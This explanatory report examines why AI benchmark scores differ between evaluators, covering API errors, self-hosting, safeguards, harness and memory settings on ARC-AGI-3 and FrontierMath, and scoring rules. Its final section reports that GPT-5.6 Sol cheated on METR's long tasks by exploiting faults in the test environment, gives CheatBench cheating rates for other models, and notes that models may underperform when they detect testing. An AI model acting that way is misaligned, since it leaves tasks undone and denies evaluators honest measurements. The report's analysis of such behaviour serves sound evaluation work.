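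Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* documents exceptions. In July 2025, Grok 4 solved one of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, a score of 2%. Eight other problems had API errors, and under its rule for that run, Epoch AI generally counted such problems as wrong. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%.

Leaving out the missing answers can be just as misleading. At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of ARC Prize's 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because o3 was more likely to solve the tasks it returned first. Counting every missing answer as wrong gives about 30%, and counting every one as right gives about 93%, so the run is very weak evidence of how o3 performs at high effort. Epoch AI handled the problem better when it tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through Fireworks, a host with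 a very high error rate. It drew 100 FrontierMath problems at random and retried each until it finished. The smaller sample widened the error bars but did not favour easy problems.

The API can also affect the score even when nothing fails. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its Responses API instead of the Chat Completions format that most hosts support. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated customer. Epoch AI did not check either developer's figures. One possible reason for the differences is that some interfaces keep a model's reasoning from one step to the next, which also matters in ARC-AGI-3.

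Tools are easier to check because the log records every call, but two tools with the same name can behave differently. Epoch AI's Python tool for FrontierMath stops after 30 seconds and doesn't keep variables between calls. An evaluator whose Python tool keeps them has tested a slightly different system.

### How CAISI checks its own servers

CAISI avoids many of these problems by running open-weight models itself. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 followed a procedure that any evaluator with enough hardware could copy:

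1. Download the weights and serve them on its own cloud servers. CAISI did not use Z.ai's API or any other company's.
2. Use the developer's recommended settings for context length, output limit, temperature, system prompt and reasoning.
3. Reproduce scores that the developer has published, and only then rely on new ones. CAISI used GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026.

CAISI (2026) had followed nearly the same steps for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with GPQA Diamond as the only score to reproduce.

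Serving the weights also means choosing their *numerical precision*, the number of bits that store each weight. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in a 16-bit version and an 8-bit one, which needs about half the memory but rounds the weights more coarsely. CAISI chose the 8-bit version because a listing on OpenRouter suggests that Z.ai itself serves it to users. The reproduced scores were partly a check that the rounding had done no serious damage. Finding out what precision another company uses is much harder. Epoch AI notes that detection methods exist, but they require a correct local copy to compare against, knowledge of the host's software and access to settings that not all hosts expose.

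A reproduced GPQA Diamond score is good evidence that CAISI's server did not cut off long answers, ignore the reasoning setting or badly damage the weights, since any of these faults would probably have lowered the score by many points. It is poor evidence against small faults, because CAISI's score of 91.4% for GLM-5.2 had a standard error of 2 points. The check might even have missed a server running the wrong model, since Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored within a point of GLM-5.2.

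The bigger gap in checking with GPQA Diamond is that it can miss faults that build up over long tasks. Suppose a server garbles 1% of its responses. GPQA Diamond takes one response per question, so the score falls by about one point, which is too little to notice. CAISI allowed up to 300 messages for each exploit-writing task in ExploitBench, and a task that used all of them would have a 95% chance of at least one garbled message. The agent might recover, but it might also lose track of the task. GPQA Diamond also has short prompts and uses no tools, so a server that mishandles very long contexts or tool calls could still reproduce the published score.

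Reproducing an agent score as well would help, but it is harder because the evaluator must first match the developer's harness and budget, and a mismatch there looks just like a serving fault. Two easier checks are reading the logs of the longest runs for malformed tool calls and cut-off messages, and running a small set of public tasks on both the evaluator's host and the developer's. Epoch AI ran the second check on DeepSeek-V3.2, and the model did equally well on Fireworks and on the developer's servers. Epoch AI could therefore keep its private problems off the developer's servers with little worry that Fireworks was degrading the answers.

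Evaluators can't host a model themselves until its weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the model's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was due to release the weights. The two institutes ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model. Anyone who runs the published weights and gets a different score should first check that the hosted and published versions perform alike on a task that both evaluators ran.

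### Safeguards on or off

Developers protect their models at two levels. *Model-level* safeguards are refusals the developer trained into the weights. *System-level* safeguards, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, sit outside the model.

When CAISI tested the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only their model-level safeguards were active, and the system-level ones were off. It ran its safeguard tests on the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which have both kinds of safeguards active. "Opus 4.8" therefore refers to two systems in the same report. CAISI says so in an appendix, but a reader who copies a number from a chart could easily miss it.

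Tests with and without a model's classifiers measure different things. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks without its classifiers and 5% with them. The 60% estimates what the model is able to do, which a government needs to know to plan for stolen weights or for an attacker who gets past the classifiers. The 5% estimates what an ordinary user can obtain, and a company that wants to use the model for security work should expect something close to it. Both figures can be correct, but the 5% can become outdated while the 60% still holds, because a developer can retune a classifier overnight without changing the weights.

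A blocked run looks the same in a pass/fail table as a run in which the model tried and failed, but the logs usually show the difference. On ten ExploitBench tasks, CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused to continue or its safeguards stopped it. If one evaluator's failed runs mostly stop after a few messages and the other's use the whole budget, safeguards are the likely cause of the difference.

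Some safeguards switch models instead of refusing. According to Semafor's *View*, a commentary, users who ask Anthropic's Fable even simple questions about biology have to use a less powerful model. A biology score for the public Fable may therefore combine results from two models. If Fable answered 80% of the tasks and got 90% right, and the weaker model answered the rest and got 50% right, the score would be 82%, which is neither model's accuracy. Evaluators can at least disclose the switch in the model's label. Moonshot AI labeled Anthropic's model "Fable 5 (with fallback)" when comparing it with its own Kimi K3, as Laurie Chen (2026) reports in *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*.

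With open-weight models, whoever hosts the model decides whether to add a system-level layer. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without one because someone running the model at home would not have one either. That person could also remove the model-level refusals, so CAISI treats its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### The dispute over OpenAI's o3

The best-known dispute of this kind began on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath (The Decoder). Earlier models had scored below 2% (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested the public model and reported a score of about 10% on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

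Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that size. With 180 problems in the first test and 290 in the second, the standard error of the gap is about 3.7 points and z is about 4.1. The two tests differed in at least four ways.

| Condition | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Prerelease | Public release |
| Compute while answering | "Aggressive" settings | What the public model offered |
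| Harness | OpenAI's own | Epoch AI's own |
| Problem set | 180 problems | 290 problems |

The word "aggressive" comes from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, quoted in Dataconomy (2025). Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs, so it says only that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more compute or the smaller set of problems.

The best evidence on the model version comes from ARC Prize, which tested o3 before and after release. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model from the December preview, was tuned for chat and other products, and did not offer as much compute as the preview had used. On ARC-AGI-1, the preview scored 76% at its lower compute setting, and the public model scored 53% at medium effort. As with the FrontierMath gap, the version and the compute changed together. Only the preview's two scores come close to isolating the effect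 of compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives 75.7% at the lower setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, a gain of 12 points on a different benchmark from FrontierMath.

Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI's announcement also gave two FrontierMath scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. The lower score matches what Epoch AI later measured. If both scores came from the same model and problems, OpenAI's settings alone could produce a gap as large as the disputed one. Glazer wrote that Epoch AI didn't know what the higher scores meant, and suggested some mix of very high compute, tools, harness and majority voting over many answers.

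The change of problem set probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If all 180 were among the later 290, the same system under the same conditions would have scored at least 15% on the larger set, even if it failed every added problem. That minimum is about three standard errors above Epoch AI's result. The added problems may still have been harder and accounted for part of the gap.

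Four conditions with two settings each make sixteen combinations, and the dispute compares only two of them. Dividing the 15 points among the four causes would require scores for some of the others, such as the prerelease model in Epoch AI's harness, but the public never had access to that model. OpenAI's relationship with the benchmark also raised suspicion, which the two scores could neither confirm nor dispel. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that Epoch AI should have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems more about the arrangement.

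People with a practical decision to make could more easily tell which score to use. A customer choosing a model for mathematics in April 2025 needed the 10% score, because no customer could buy the system that scored 25%. A forecaster interested in what OpenAI could build with a generous budget had good reason to look at the 25% score, with some doubt about how OpenAI had obtained it. Neither score is now much use for judging current models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so testing the public o3 on the current version would produce a third score and would not explain the first two.

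## Checking how each evaluator elicited the system's ability

Two evaluators can test the same system and get very different results because one gave it a better chance to show what it can do. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one version of TR87, a puzzle game in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, but 97.1% with a specially built program called the Duke harness, according to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The 0% score accurately recorded what happened, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that Opus 4.6 could not solve the game.

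Failures are weaker evidence about a system's ability than successes. A system that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but one that fails may have the ability and be held back by the prompt, tools or budget. B's score of 61%, compared with A's 78%, may therefore reflect weak elicitation. It is also possible that A adjusted its prompts and tools until they suited its own tasks, in which case its 78% would not carry over to new ones. An analyst should check both evaluators' records for both problems.

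### Seven settings to compare

| Setting | What to compare in the two records | Typical sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text, including anything about what the grader wants | Work that breaks a rule which only the other prompt stated |
| Tools | Each tool's definition and limits | Malformed or rejected tool calls |
| Memory between steps | What the harness sends back to the model at each step, and what it drops | Forgotten plans, and discoveries made twice |
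| Reasoning effort | The level, and whether the evaluator ran one level or several | Token counts that do not fit the level |
| Token and time budget | Limits per reply, per task and per run, and the computing resources of the test machine | Cut-off outputs, and runs that stop in mid-task |
| Number of attempts | Attempts per task, and the rule for combining them | Several runs per task in one log only |
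| Tuning on the test | Which tasks the evaluator used when choosing all the other settings | Gains that vanish on fresh tasks |

A single line in a prompt can change whether a model passes a test. On SWE-bench Verified, hidden tests decide whether a model has fixed a software bug. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains why its prompt tells the model not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly reorganise the code, rename a method, and fail because the hidden tests still call the method by its old name.

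Prompts can also differ between models in the same table. On FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra message that asked for clean code that followed each project's conventions, with no unnecessary test files. OpenAI says it did not optimise the message for the benchmark. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the footnote about this message is attached only to Astra's scores, so Astra's 64.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.6% may have come from different prompts.

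The number of attempts is easy to correct for if the evaluator logged each attempt, and almost impossible to correct for from a headline figure. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had given Sol the same 55.9% chance on each attempt, four independent attempts would have solved

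1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴ ≈ 96%

of them. The real gain was much smaller, presumably because Sol solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and extra attempts help only with the tasks in between. An analyst who knows only a one-attempt rate therefore can't calculate the four-attempt rate.

A comparison of budgets should cover every level where a limit applies. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of new input and output per SWE-bench task, plus 20 million tokens of text that the model has already processed. Its harness shows the model its remaining budget after each turn and forces it to submit its current work when the budget runs out. Epoch AI has rarely seen a model reach these limits. An evaluator with a tenth of the budget and no reminders might often see models run out, and would then record many unfinished fixes as failures.

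### What weak elicitation looks like in a transcript

Some of the signs are obvious in a few failed runs. Cut-off answers suggest an output limit, which may come from the harness rather than the host. Repeated error messages about badly formatted commands suggest that the tools expect a different format from the one the model learned in training. Harnesses differ in how they handle such errors. The harness described in ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* prompts the model again when it sends ARC-AGI-3 an invalid structured reply. A stricter harness might count the same reply as a wasted turn, which would make formatting errors look like poor play.

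Memory problems are harder to spot because they look like a lack of ability. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces to see the thinking behind two very low scores, 0.43% and 0.18%. Prompted by that analysis, OpenAI read some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. Its researchers also saw the model spend a long time on each move and make little progress, but they traced much of the confusion to the harness, which was deleting the model's reasoning after every action.

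An analyst can tell these explanations apart by reading the exact request that the harness sent before a puzzling move. If the request contained the plan and the model ignored it, the failure is evidence about the model, but if the harness had already dropped the plan, the model had nothing to follow. The analyst can classify 50 failed runs from each evaluator this way and compare the counts. The comparison shows which setting to vary first. It doesn't show how much that setting affects the score, because a model that still had its plan might have failed anyway.

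### How tuning on the test shows

Choosing the best setting on the same tasks that produce the final score inflates that score, even if all the settings are equally good. Suppose B tries 20 equally good prompts, and luck moves each score by about 2 points. The highest of the 20 scores will average 3.7 points above the true rate. If B then runs the winning prompt on fresh tasks, this inflation disappears.

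Deliberate tuning can raise a score much more. ARC Prize released a "harness" that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying moves that humans made, but it has no ability on new games. For this reason, ARC Prize never puts scores from the public games on its official leaderboard.

Most tuned harnesses fall somewhere in between. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. The results were extremely uneven. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game, TR87, but left it at 0% on another, BP35. ARC Prize concludes that gains on familiar games do not transfer to unfamiliar ones. That is probably right as a general warning, but these two scores are not a clean comparison of seen and unseen games, because neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three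 games that ARC Prize names as the researchers' targets.

The better test is to settle every choice on one set of tasks and then measure the gain on another. The Next Web mentions that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, completed all the levels with Nvidia's own harness. To interpret that result, a reader would need to know which games Nvidia's engineers had looked at while they built the harness. (Gains can also vanish on fresh tasks because the system had found a way to cheat on the old ones, which is a matter for the scoring check.)

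### How OpenAI nearly tripled a score with two settings

ARC-AGI-3 became the subject of a real dispute about elicitation in July 2026. At each turn of a game, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells as text and chooses one action. It gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. For each completed level, the score depends on how many actions the model took (a) compared with a typical successful human (h):

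level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A score of 30% therefore does not mean that the model solved 30% of the games.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the developers' servers during testing. OpenAI found this odd for a model that had finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with the official harness and 38.3% with two OpenAI API settings turned on. The higher-scoring run used a sixth of the output tokens.

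The first setting is *retained reasoning*. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each reply. ARC Prize's harness kept the replies but not the reasoning, so at each new turn Sol could see only its past moves and some brief notes. Suppose Sol had worked out that a blue tile opens a gate, decided to move left three times to reach it, and replied only "left". On the next turn it would see that it had moved left and would have to work out why. With retained reasoning, the API gives the model its earlier reasoning with each new request. OpenAI says Sol then spent less time on each move and followed more coherent strategies.

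The second setting is *compaction*, which replaced *rolling truncation*. With rolling truncation, the official harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 grids. ARC Prize mentions a level that takes humans about 50 actions, and a model that took as many would lose access to its first moves before it finished. Compaction summarises the older part of the conversation instead. A summary can leave out something important, as OpenAI acknowledges in its launch post for Astra, but it keeps some of the information that truncation would delete.

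OpenAI credits both settings but reports one score for the two together, so the 25-point gain can't be divided between them. The gain is also specific to the public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Claude Opus 5, then the official leader. Those scores come from different games, harnesses and effort levels. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window allowed only a high-effort run of Opus 5, while OpenAI ran Sol at maximum effort. Opus 5 led Sol by 30.2% to 7.8% on the semi-private games with the official harness. Nobody has published scores that show which model leads when both have good memory.

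### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both ways. Its *Standard harness* gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. Its *Provider Adapter harness* uses the developer's own features for managing memory, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives scores and costs on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort. The last column is the difference between the two harnesses' scores.

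| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

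Astra's two best-known scores are 62.7% with the Standard harness at maximum effort and 99.9% with the adapter at high effort. The effort levels differ because OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort. The fair comparison at maximum effort is 62.7% against 98.6%. At low effort, it is 17.5% against 98.0%, a gap more than twice as large.

So the harness's effect on the score depends on the reasoning effort, a relationship statisticians call an *interaction*. The effect of effort likewise depends on the harness. Raising the effort from low to maximum adds 45 points with the Standard harness and less than one with the adapter. Adding 36 points to another model's Standard score to "correct" it would assume that the gap between harnesses is constant, but it varies with effort even for Astra.

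The gaps are harder to interpret because the adapter scores are so close to the 100% maximum. All six lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the size of each gap depends almost entirely on how badly Astra did with the Standard harness. On harder games, more effort might well have raised the adapter scores too and changed the gaps, but the ARC-AGI-3 scores are too near the maximum to show this. The small differences among the adapter scores mean little, because ARC Prize's policy is to run each condition once rather than average several runs.

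In the Standard column, Astra scored higher with reasoning turned off (35.2%) than at low effort (17.5%). Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 18 points, since its standard error is at most about 8 points if the 55 games are independent. ARC Prize does not explain the result. One possible reason is that with reasoning turned off, Astra did its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward, whereas at low effort it thought in private and lost the result each time. The run without reasoning was also the most expensive of the twelve, which is consistent with Astra writing at length. This explanation is a guess, but someone could check it against the replays.

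The adapter runs were cheaper at every level of effort. All six cost about $118,000, compared with $240,000 for the Standard runs. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, including public games, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. A budget limit would therefore have hurt the Standard runs more. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but all twelve of these runs cost more than that. When a run's budget differs from the stated policy, the analyst should use the run's actual budget.

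### Whether the Standard harness changed between July and September

Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 62.7% is fair only if the Standard harness was the same in both tests, and ARC Prize's descriptions of it changed. The prompt in the April paper includes the words "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". In September, ARC Prize described a harness that carries forward notes the model chooses to keep "throughout the environment". Both could describe the same software, since a model chooses what to put in its reply. But the rolling truncation that OpenAI described in July would eventually have deleted old notes, which fits poorly with "throughout".

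ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) has no entry after 14 April, when ARC Prize revised the scoring and updated 15 of the games. This is weak evidence that the harness, which connects the games to a model, stayed the same, because the changelog covers only the toolkit that runs the games. The harness has its own public code repository, where someone could check for changes between the two test dates. Until someone does, a changed harness may explain some of Astra's 55-point lead over Sol. It is hard to believe that it would explain most of the lead, but rerunning Sol with the September version of the harness would settle the question.

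### A shared interface or the developer's own settings

ARC Prize has good reasons to use a minimal interface. It wants to measure how well a model copes with something new, and if a harness has built-in strategies, the score partly depends on the skill of the people who wrote them. If every model gets the same prompt and no extra tools, no developer can gain by building a better harness. ARC Prize compares this to a person who walks into its testing centre without having heard of the games. It also argues that a truly general AI should manage under these conditions by deciding for itself what to write down.

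Astra's 62.7% supports that last argument, because it shows that a model can do quite well with the Standard harness if it keeps good notes. Sol's low score was then partly due to poor notes, which are a real weakness but not the one most readers would infer from a low score on a test of exploring and planning. The comparison with people is also less fair than it sounds, since a person in the testing centre remembers what they were thinking one move ago. And the April prompt told the model that its reply would be kept, but didn't warn it that its private reasoning would not be.

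OpenAI argues that deleting the reasoning tests the model in a condition few customers will encounter, because it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. The settings are available to every API user, and OpenAI did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3. The results for Astra strengthen this argument. ARC Prize found a very large gain on the semi-private games, where the gain should have shrunk if the settings had merely suited the public ones.

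OpenAI has a stake in the result. It looked for faults in the harness because its own model had scored badly, and nobody has an equal incentive to look for faults that raise a score. Deployment settings also change. OpenAI announced in its launch post for Astra that Codex would soon keep notes and search its earlier context instead of relying on repeated summaries. An evaluation with compaction matched Codex in July but may no longer match it a few months later, while a plain shared harness can stay the same for years.

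François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general API settings that are open to all users. He conceded that this could put developers on unequal terms, but thought it acceptable if the settings and cost are clearly reported. This distinction is sensible, although where it falls will change. ARC Prize predicts in its paper that the best ideas from outside harnesses will end up inside the developers' products, as happened when step-by-step prompting developed into reasoning models.

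ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. The Standard score shows how models compare when each has the same plain interface, and the adapter score shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Labels let readers choose between the two scores, but ARC Prize does not include them on every page. Its *Results* page lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column without naming the harness for either, so readers may compare scores from different harnesses, as many news reports did at launch.

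### Choosing between a standard harness and the strongest one

Harnesses differ in more than their memory settings, and the choice of harness can also change scores substantially on ordinary programming work. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. A difference in harness alone could account for most of the 17-point gap between A and B.

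The best choice of harness depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Epoch AI considers a simple shared harness, such as mini-SWE-agent, usually good enough for comparing models. Sharing a harness means that score differences don't come from using different harnesses, although the shared one may still suit some models better than others. Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. These are harder to set up and to reproduce, and an evaluator who customises the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test.

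A standard harness also ages. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its own harness for SWE-bench Verified, together with the test environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. The models had not improved, so the old scores had understated what they could do. Epoch AI handled the change well. It gave the new set-up its own version number, reran the most important models, and by default shows only results from the new version onwards. Because it changed several things at once, however, nobody can say how much of the rise came from the harness. (Epoch AI has since labelled the benchmark "flawed", so its scores now need care for other reasons too.)

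A result from the strongest available harness is only a lower bound on what the system can do, because someone may later build a better harness and a model may underperform when it detects that it is being tested. A safety institute that wants to know the most an attacker could do with a model should therefore ask how hard the evaluator tried to elicit the model's ability. An estimate is more convincing if the evaluator reports how much time it spent on elicitation and whether the last few improvements were still raising the score.

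If the records show that A used the strongest harness it could build and B used a standard one, both results are valid. A's 78% is the better guide to what the model can do with extensive engineering, provided the gain holds on fresh tasks. B's 61% should be used to compare the model with others that B tested in the same way. The buyer who needs 70% should find out which harness is closer to the product on offer. If the product resembles neither, the buyer will have to test it directly.

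## Checking how the outputs were scored

A and B could have reported 78% and 61% for equally good work from the same system, given the same prompts and budget, because A passed work that B would have failed. If both evaluators saved the system's outputs, an analyst can check this without running the system again. The analyst applies each scoring rule to both sets of outputs and compares the four resulting scores, two of which are the published ones.

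| | Scored by A's rule | Scored by B's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A's outputs | 78% (published) | To be calculated |
| B's outputs | To be calculated | 61% (published) |

If both sets of outputs score about 78% by A's rule and about 61% by B's, the rules account for the whole gap, and nothing in the scores suggests that the system behaved differently for the two evaluators. If A's outputs score about 78% by either rule and B's score about 61% by either, the rules account for none of the gap. If the results fall in between, the rules explain part of it. The size of that part may depend on whose outputs are rescored, since switching from A's rule to B's could lower the score of A's outputs by 12 points and that of B's by only 4.

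Rescoring is cheap, and the answer is unusually clear. Each row of the table contains one fixed set of outputs, so neither the choice of tasks nor randomness in the model's answers can explain a difference between the columns. (If a language model does the grading, its own randomness can, so the analyst should run the grader several times.) The work has four steps:

1. Compare the results item by item and list every output that passes by one rule and fails by the other. Two rules can produce the same overall rate and still disagree about many outputs.
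2. Sort the disagreements by cause. Common ones are software that fails to find the answer in the text, different treatment of unfinished runs or cheating, and a stricter standard for finished work.
3. Ask people to judge a sample without telling them which evaluator an output came from or which rule it passed. The sample should include some outputs on which the rules agree, because both rules may be wrong.
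4. Report the result by each rule, with the causes and the reviewers' findings beside it.

The sample in step 3 can be small. If reviewers agree with A on 40 of 50 disputed outputs, the Wilson interval for A's share of all the disputed outputs is 67% to 89%. Sorting by cause also matters for the records, because the evaluator should correct a result if the software missed a correct answer, but not if the standard was strict, since that is a choice rather than an error.

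### Software that misses the answer

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, show how much a scoring fault can lower measured accuracy. They tested five small open models on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test unrelated to ARC Prize's games. One of their prompts asked the models to reason before answering, but the scoring software read only the first character of each reply. A reply that began with "Let" and ended with the correct letter therefore counted as wrong. Average accuracy was 14.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

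Karmakar and Chatterjee then searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is B", and average accuracy rose to 75.5%. The change in scoring therefore caused the entire 61-point difference. With four other prompts that did not ask for reasoning, the models averaged 79.6%.

The improved software still made mistakes. It scored Qwen-2.5-7B at 71.0% because some of the model's replies had become repetitive before reaching the length limit, which disrupted the search. When Karmakar and Chatterjee added "Final answer:" to the end of each saved reply and had the model generate one more letter, Qwen scored 89.6%. This went slightly beyond rescoring because the model got another chance to answer, but it shows that the improved software's score was probably far too low.

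The same fault can make rescoring misleading. Suppose A's prompt asked for reasoning first, B's asked for a single letter, and B's software reads only the first character. Each rule works well with its own prompt, but nearly all of A's outputs would fail under B's rule. The table would then show a large scoring effect that played no part in the original gap. An analyst should read a few dozen of the new failures before relying on either of the calculated scores.

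An older dispute shows that saved text isn't always enough for rescoring. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, noticed that LLaMA 65B's score on MMLU was far below the one in the model's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of the test. The original code picked whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability. HELM counted an answer as correct only if the model would generate the right letter next. The leaderboard's software compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text.

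The two scores for LLaMA 65B in Every Eval Ever, 63.7% and 48.8%, match those from HELM and the leaderboard's software. The original code gave 63.6%. Falcon-40B fell much less, from 55.8% with the original code to 52.7% with the leaderboard's software, so it ranked above LLaMA only on the leaderboard. GPT-NeoX-20B, a weak model, rose from 26.2% to 33.3%, so no single correction would have converted one kind of score into another. Because the prompts also differed slightly, the scoring rules may not explain the whole difference. Two of the three rules need probabilities that a reply's text doesn't contain, so an evaluator who saved only the text could not have applied them later. The software's maintainers eventually changed it to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

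### Three time horizons from one set of runs

A scoring rule also has to cover runs in which the model cheated. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and got estimates of 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours from the same runs, depending on how it scored the cheating.

All three are 50% time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a time horizon is not how long the model can run. A model with an 11-hour horizon might take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person 11 hours.

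METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The time horizon then depended on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
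| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

The intervals for the 11.3-hour and 71-hour estimates overlap, but chance can't explain the difference because both estimates come from the same runs. The same was true of METR's correction in March.

Dropping the disputed runs removes the data that METR most needed. Short tasks that Sol almost always completes provide little information about where its success rate falls to 50%. Long tasks provide much more, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer. Without the runs in which Sol cheated, METR had no data for several long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

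Dropping runs can also bias the estimate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator drops those runs. If the model could have solved only one of the four honestly, the correct rate is 40%, so dropping the four runs overstates the model's success rate. This happens whenever a model cheats mainly on tasks that it can't otherwise solve. METR does not report whether Sol cheated mainly on such tasks.

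In that example, the honest rate has to lie between 30% and 70%, but 11.3 and 270 hours are not firm limits in the same way. Any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success under all three treatments, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. The 270-hour estimate is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its suite reliable. For these reasons, METR called none of the estimates a robust measurement and relied on other evidence to judge how capable Sol was. Averaging the three estimates would not help, because no scoring rule produces the mean.

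People who want to give Sol real work should still prefer the rule that counts cheating as failure, because a task the model cheated on remains undone. The choice also affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. If cheating counts as success, Sol is far ahead of both.

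Models differ so much in how often they cheat that one correction could not work for all of them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, measures cheating with a benchmark called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports CheatBench rates of 78% for Grok and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. Those rates probably don't carry over to METR's tasks, but with a gap that wide, changing the scoring rule could cut one model's score drastically and barely affect another's.

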